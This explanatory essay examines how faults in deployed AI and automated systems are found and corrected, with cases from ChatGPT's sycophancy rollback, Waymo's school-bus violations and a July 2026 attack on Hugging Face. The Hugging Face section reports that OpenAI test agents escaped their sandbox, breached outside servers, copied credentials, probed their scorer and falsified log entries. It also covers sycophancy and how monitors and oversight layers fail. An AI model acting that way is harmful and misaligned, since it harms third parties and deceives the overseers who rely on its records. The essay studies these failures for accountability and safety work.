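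The suit relies on laws that are not specific to AI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so OpenAI's public assurances about safety matter to the case. Public nuisance law concerns interference with rights that a community shares. California will have to persuade a court that this concept, often applied to hazards such as pollution, also fits risky software tests.

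OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, which bears on whether voluntary disclosure is enough. IBTimes UK stresses that the company reported the 80 cases itself, that they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor. But outsiders cannot judge how serious the undisclosed cases were without details. A state agency could also manage 80 short reports, which weakens the argument that a broader reporting duty would overwhelm it.

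OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

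California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. An order to monitor tests properly and report escapes might change the company's behaviour more than either sum, but no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

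## Once deviation is found, is it corrected?

A company that finds a deviation can correct it in several ways, which differ in speed, reach and what else they change. Some are much easier for a hosted system, which runs on the company's own servers.

| Corrective action | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing instructions or filters | Hours | Every user of a hosted system | The fault stays in the model, and a filter may block harmless requests |
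| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours to days | Every user of a hosted system | Users lose the update's improvements and get older faults back |
| Restricting use | Hours | The places, times or tasks that the operator rules out | Users lose part of the service |
| Retraining or rewriting code | Days to months | Every copy that receives the update | Other behaviour may change |
| Recall | Weeks to months | Every affected product that the manufacturer can trace | Owners may have to do without the product during repairs |
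| Withdrawal | Hours for a hosted system | Everyone who uses the company's servers | Users also lose the parts that worked |

For a car, as for a medical device, a recall may involve no more than a software update.

Rollback works only if the provider has kept a version that behaved well, including the instructions, filters and software around the model. It also does not help when the problem comes from a change in the model's inputs. If the invented hospital's new records program sent temperatures in Fahrenheit, last year's model would misread them too.

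Retraining a model to correct one kind of case can change how it handles others, because it uses the same weights for many kinds of case. Suppose the triage model adds 0.2 to a patient's score for being over 75 and 0.6 for a fever, and sends anyone with at least 0.5 to the fast queue. The 84-year-old without a fever scores 0.2 and goes to the slow queue, while a 30-year-old with a fever scores 0.6 and goes to the fast one. The provider then retrains the model only on older patients, among whom fever is a weaker sign of urgency, and the model now adds 0.5 for age and 0.4 for fever. The 84-year-old moves to the fast queue, but the 30-year-old now scores 0.4 and moves to the slow one. A test on older patients alone would show the improvement but miss the new error.

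A developer cannot recall model weights it has publicly released. It can publish a corrected model and ask hosts to switch, but existing copies will keep working. The Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator who said of open-source models that "you can't roll these things back", which is true for the developer. Anyone who runs such a model can keep an old version and return to it, which ChatGPT's users cannot do. But nobody can make every user go back, and someone who benefits from the fault has no reason to.

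### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It praised and agreed with users excessively, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour broke the company's own policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy.

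OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and reinforcing the answers with the highest combined score. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these measures. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

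For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each add 10 percentage points to the weight on approval, training still favours the honest answer with either change alone, but favours flattery with both. Testing each change separately would miss this, so someone has to test the model with both changes for sycophancy.

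None of OpenAI's release tests for the combined model specifically measured sycophancy. Its offline tests, run on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but approval is a poor check on sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results from the offline tests and the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

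VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users, AI experts and former executives warned of the problem. OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and by Sunday 27 April it had recognised that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The rollback was therefore complete about two days after OpenAI recognised the fault and five days after the first users received the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a great many people were exposed in those five days.

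In the meantime, outsiders had to guess at the cause. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions as a stopgap, so those changes may have been part of the repair rather than the cause.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with behaviour or personality block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance and had given too little detail in its release notes about what had changed.

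The rollback ended the sudden increase in sycophancy, but OpenAI's account gives no sycophancy score for either version. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the restored version may still have been sycophantic. In its GPT-5 safety report that August, OpenAI found that the latest GPT-4o was still considerably more sycophantic than the new model.

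### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, found it harder to show that a repair had worked. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's software had a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles.

Waymo explained what went wrong in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then wrongly calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on.

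On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first case that the company attributes to this fault. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from a media report about a car in Atlanta that had driven around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. It opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

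The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district in Texas to review video from its buses, which carry cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said no bus driver had reported a Waymo (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). By 20 November, the district had found 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. It set them out in a letter to Waymo (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one case, a car drove past while a student was still in the road.

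Waymo decided on 30 October to issue an urgent fix. After what it calls "successful validation", it installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it assured the district that updates were in place. The district counted five violations after that assurance, although some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. It demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to stop operating at those times, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

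Waymo kept operating, and on 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the fix, one of its cars passed a school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district letter quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The next day, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, but the recall required no further work because Waymo counted the November update as the remedy. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations and again declined to suspend service.

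In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) puts the total at 24 by mid-January.

One of these had a different cause from the fault Waymo had repaired. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could not have prevented this, because a person made the error. Remote assistants are part of the deployed system too, so checking only the driving software would not have been enough.

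Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had been adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and police can issue a citation only if somebody sees or records the violation. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argued that the recorded cases were probably a small part of a problem that also occurred in places where buses had no cameras.

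### How to check that a repair worked

Companies often skip the last step of a correction, checking that the unwanted behaviour has stopped and that nothing else has broken. Waymo's engineers found a plausible cause and removed it, but the cars kept illegally passing school buses. Evidence already suggested that the August release was not the only cause. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), so at least one came before that release. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 20 November.

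Austin's recordings could have served as a simple test. If violations occur at random at an average of 1.5 a week, the chance of seeing none in $t$ weeks of school is:

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-1.5t}$$

If the fix had not changed the rate of violations, the chance of two weeks of school without one would have been about 5 per cent. Two clean weeks would therefore have been fair evidence that the fix had reduced the rate, but a violation occurred on 1 December, before two weeks had passed.

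The district's count then rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 in mid-January, which is five more violations in about five weeks of school, allowing for holidays. The old rate would have produced seven or eight on average, and five or fewer about one time in four by chance, so the count is weak evidence of any improvement. However, Waymo had recently expanded its service area in Austin, so violations per mile may have fallen by more than the count suggests.

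Showing that violations have become rare takes much longer than showing that they have become less common. By the same calculation as for an auditor's clean sample, ruling out a rate of one violation per 36-week school year in Austin would take 108 weeks (3 × 36) without a violation. Pooling records from many cities would be faster. Staged tests with real buses would also be faster, if the tests included the remote assistants and ordinary morning traffic around the bus.

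The check also has to cover behaviour that the fix was not meant to change. Waymo's fix made the cars less likely to move out of another vehicle's way when a school bus had stopped. Engineers would need to test whether a car waiting behind a bus still makes room for an ambulance. The recall report mentions validation but does not describe the tests or their results. Outsiders had to rely on Waymo's account of the repair, as they did with OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring.

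### Faults that come back

Waymo's cars also repeatedly entered construction zones on freeways. The company stopped offering freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the permanent remedy was still under development and Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that rides resumed in July.

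About four months later, on 5 November, three of the cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said this happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

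Restrictions can also fail if the operator makes them too narrow. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo responded to cars driving into standing water by updating its maps and tightening its limits on operating in bad weather, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April. Yet in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

| Case | Time taken | What happened afterwards |
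|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | About two days from recognising the fault to completing the rollback | Some sycophancy remained |
| Waymo and school buses | 56 days from the first recorded case to the last car's update | Violations continued into 2026 |
| Waymo and freeway construction zones | About two months from pausing rides to resuming them | Similar incidents in November |

These are well-known failures at two companies, so they cannot show how often repairs fail in general. Waymo's operations are also unusually visible, because school buses carry cameras and police are on the roads. A chatbot's fault could return in private conversations, where no one outside the company could count the cases.

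### When a company does not want to stop

The Austin district wanted Waymo to give up more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. Losing freeways also hurts its business, because, as Engadget notes, it can make journeys longer and change how Waymo's prices compare with those of Uber and Lyft. The operator bears these losses immediately, while most of the benefit of stopping goes to people who are not its customers.

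The district's request that Waymo pause was reasonable, at least until a test had shown that its cars now stayed stopped for school buses, because the violations endangered children and the evidence showed that the fix had not ended them. Waymo had a serious argument for continuing, since human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five did in the January incident, and replacing its cars with human-driven ones could have led to more violations. But the recall report mentions information about human drivers without giving any rates, so the district could not check the comparison. The law also requires every driver to stop, regardless of what others do.

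Fines did little to stop violations by Waymo's cars. Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas Waymo paid each ticket on time and the violations continued. A fleet's behaviour changes only if the company decides that the fines or the bad publicity justify changing the software or the service.

Users may also resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because many users objected. Some had come to depend on the older model for companionship or emotional support. A company that wants to withdraw an overly agreeable model may therefore have to disappoint the people most attached to it.

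Whether deviation is corrected often depends on outside pressure. Mumtaz and colleagues found that 57.5 per cent of their 480 incidents involved suspension or removal, mostly after such pressure. Authorities differ in their legal power to force a correction. The Austin district could issue tickets and threaten to sue. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate and recommend changes but cannot order them. NHTSA can order a recall, but only after it formally finds a defect and lets the manufacturer respond, so most recalls begin voluntarily, as Waymo's did. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply, providers will have their own duty to act, and authorities will also be able to order them to correct or withdraw a system.

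California's DMV could act much faster because Waymo needs its permission to operate. On 11 November 2026, six days after the cars entered the construction zone, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

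Under the DMV's ban, Waymo loses business until it can show that its repair works. In the school-bus case, Waymo kept its cars on the road while NHTSA investigated whether the repair had failed. That investigation began almost a year after the company had declared the update complete.

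## Do the measures work better in combination?

The invented hospital could use several of these measures at once. A drift test would raise an alarm about its older patients within a week, and matching scores with outcomes would show that the system now finds only 80 in 100 urgent patients. Explanations of a few missed cases would point to temperature. Because the hospital has a duty to stop using a dangerous system, nurses would take over triage again, and a certifier could test the retrained model. No single measure could do all of this, which is the case for combining them.

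But when measures do different jobs, they must all succeed to correct the problem. Suppose that noticing the fall, finding its cause, deciding to act and repairing the model each succeed 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All four then succeed only 41 per cent of the time. A backup helps if it does the same job as an existing measure. If each step had two independent measures that each worked 80 per cent of the time, a step would fail only 4 per cent of the time, and all four steps would succeed 85 per cent of the time.

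### When backups fail together

Suppose a monitor, an auditor and a certifier each miss one deviation in five. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same deviation only 0.8 per cent of the time. But suppose that half of each one's misses have a single cause, such as a gap in the hospital's log. Then 10 per cent of deviations escape everyone who relies on the log. In general, if each of $n$ layers misses a share $m$ of deviations, and a share $s$ escapes all of them for the same reason, the share that no layer catches is:

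$$s + (1-s)\left(\frac{m-s}{1-s}\right)^n$$

The second term covers the deviations that the layers miss independently. With $m$ at 0.2 and $s$ at 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Number of layers | Missed by all, if failures are independent | Missed by all, if half of each layer's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

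A fourth layer with the same blind spot as the first three would add almost nothing. A weaker check that misses half of all deviations, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the share that goes undetected from 10.1 to 5.1 per cent. At the hospital, a nurse could provide such a check by phoning a random sample of slow-queue patients each week to ask what happened to them.

These numbers are only illustrations, but an old experiment with ordinary software suggests that shared failures are common. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran every version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

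Measures for overseeing AI are likely to share several causes of failure. Monitors, auditors and investigators often read the same logs, which the developer keeps. They may also rely on the same evaluations. The flattering version of ChatGPT passed both OpenAI's prepared tests and its user trial, neither of which measured flattery. A proof and a certificate can rest on the same faulty specification, as they could have with the Boeing 737 MAX. If the provider pays both the auditor and the certifier, both have a reason to be lenient.

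A good backup check therefore uses different evidence from the check it backs up. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to detect false statements by a language model. One is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers disagree, which misses errors the model repeats every time. The other is to check each claim against a reference, such as a clinical guideline, which can catch repeated errors but fails if the reference is wrong or doesn't cover the claim. In the paper's example, the guideline supports three of an answer's four claims. The resulting score of 0.75 is below the chosen threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a person for review.

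### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, whose website lets people share AI models and data, is unusually well documented. It shows how a company can receive alarms and still fail to stop a problem. It is poor evidence of how often products misbehave, because the OpenAI agents responsible were under evaluation rather than in use by customers, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do.

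OpenAI's technical report describes the test, ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of those are probably impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without free access to the internet, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave one another messages and get online. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed.

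OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the shared service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service with some fixes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

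| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | Agents first obtain confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, and then run their own commands there |
| 12 to 13 | Agents copy credentials, data and source code until Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
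| 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, links the two incidents and blocks the test |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it was using a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. It then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The filters worked as intended, but they delayed the response to the attack. Hugging Face switched to a freely downloadable model on its own computers and finished the analysis within hours.

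OpenAI connected its agents to the first breach nine days after it happened. Its alarm on 19 July concerned different activity, and the link became clear only when the two companies compared credentials. Much of the evidence had been in the agents' written reasoning, where they openly discussed cheating. But OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of coding agents that its employees used, and had paid less attention to research tests.

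The June and July alarms had worked, so better detection alone might not have prevented the attack. The problem was the decision about what to do next. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing and failing to act on several warning signs, and the company accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. The California Attorney General alleges that the company also broke its own internal policies.

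### What the investigators recovered

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and the records of their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI's technical report gives a similar account. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the required answer, but believed the scorer would reject it unless they had obtained it by the permitted method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's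 version of the test did not check this. Hiding the answers would therefore not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

METR partly checked one record against another by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of activity on the main message board. It also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently only as small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records, but anyone who relies on such logs needs to know which is right.

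Other parts of the investigation were less independent. OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions, but OpenAI supplied the records and set the dates. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the planned repairs. The AI agents that helped with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack under investigation. The researchers noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

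### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also adopted a rule for the most severe alarms: staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alarm in the June failure was real, so responders following this rule would have stopped the test if they had classed the alarm as that severe.

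OpenAI later replayed the recorded attack through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence because engineers already knew about the attack when they improved the system, and a replay cannot show whether staff would have paused the test.

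An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alarm three minutes later. That is much faster than in July, but it is only one case, with no false-alarm rate given.

The safeguards on OpenAI's products might also have prevented much of the attack. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by more than 99 per cent when they were given the instructions and software that surround Codex, its coding product. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. METR thought the usual security filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but did not investigate this. Both of OpenAI's results come from its own tests, which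 it ran after it knew what to look for.

### How faults in products came to light

Three cases of deployed systems, described earlier, show a similar dependence on outsiders.

| Fault | Who noticed | Time from start to repair | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | 5 days | Rollback to the earlier version |
| Misrouted Claude requests, 2025 | Users | 30 days | Routing fix |
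| Waymo cars passing school buses, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring, a media report and a school district | 89 days from the faulty release to the last car's update | Software update, after which violations continued |

In these three accounts, no audit, certificate or explanation of an output revealed the fault. Such measures may have prevented other faults that never became public, so three cases are not enough to show that they are useless. But a company that relied on them and ignored its users would have missed a lot.

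Safeguards can also improve one another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company first gave a model that could work for long periods to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in ways that pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. A company that connects its safeguards well in one part of its work can evidently still fail to do so elsewhere.

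### Frameworks that join the layers

Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and 12 laws, standards and guidance documents to develop their Layered Accountability Architecture Framework. Its four layers cover where the model and data came from, how the application works, how people oversee it, and how an organisation governs it and remedies harm. Clear roles, traceable records and continuous monitoring are part of all four layers.

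The framework is most useful where it makes somebody responsible for a technical setting. The threshold of 0.85 in the earlier example belongs to the application layer, and the organisation must record why it chose that number. A higher threshold would catch more false statements but also send more correct answers to reviewers.

Chaturvedi and colleagues call the framework "a synthesis of the surveyed evidence rather than a validated artefact", so nobody yet knows whether organisations that adopt it correct more deviations. The studies behind it do little to answer this, because researchers have argued for most of the mechanisms without measuring them. The review also states that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU had postponed them, so an organisation that relied on the review for legal guidance would be wrong about its current duties.

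An organisation could also adopt every layer in name only. A review committee can meet every month without ever changing a decision, and an auditor who checks only its minutes might not notice. The auditor would learn more by counting how often the committee delayed, restricted or stopped a system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that an internal advisory group may review the company's safety decisions and that a board committee may oversee them. The company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that its process can change a decision but not how much either body contributed.

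A safety case combines the evidence in one argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

The hospital's safety case might start with the claim that the triage system sends at least 90 in 100 urgent patients to the fast queue. Three further claims would support it:

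- The system achieved 92 in tests.
- The hospital's patients resemble those in the tests.
- Staff will notice and act within a week if either of these facts changes.

Each claim needs evidence and someone responsible for it. When the neighbouring hospital closes, the second claim becomes false, so the argument no longer holds even though the model and its certificate are unchanged. Writing the assumption down gives somebody a reason to check it. But if the writers never think of the patients' ages, the safety case will omit them, just as the tests do.

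A safety case can fail badly, as one did in military aviation. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had a long record of flying safely.

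In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on the most capable models. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. There appears to be no public comparison of AI projects with and without them, so their effect on detecting and correcting deviation remains untested.

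Some of the proposal's details address shared causes of failure. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal recommends storing records of agents' work so that nobody can alter them later, and pausing a run automatically after a severe alarm. Unalterable storage would stop an agent from deleting evidence, but not from falsifying an entry before the system stores it, as some agents did in July.

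### Gaps between the layers

Even good layers can fail if nobody is responsible for passing information from one to the next. The cases suggest several places to look.

- **From an alarm to a decision.** OpenAI's 30-minute rule now makes pausing the default for severe alarms. A nurse who receives the hospital's alarm would need similar authority to switch to manual triage.
- **From the victim to the developer.** Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, while OpenAI held the agents' records without knowing that they concerned Hugging Face. A shared contact point for comparing stolen credentials might have connected the two sooner.
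- **From testing to use.** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that customers use and only some internal ones, while the September proposal covers only reinforcement learning. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from there to customers. A model that never leaves research also needs somebody to answer for it.
- **From an investigation to a repair.** METR's assignment did not include OpenAI's planned repairs. Investigators who have just learned how a failure happened are well placed to check the remedy, but somebody has to ask them and give them access.
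- **From a repair to the earlier evidence.** A retrained triage model may need new tests, a new explanation for staff and a revised safety case. If the engineers who retrained it are the only people who know about the change, all of these will describe the old model.

An organisation could look for such gaps with drills. The hospital could plant a known fault in a copy of the triage system, feed it old charts and time how long staff take to notice the fault, find its cause and order manual triage. This would test every step, including the decision that failed at OpenAI in June. Twenty successful drills in a row would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above about 14 per cent for faults like the planted ones. The drills should also include faults that the hospital's own log does not record, because a drill that relies on the log cannot test whether staff would catch them.
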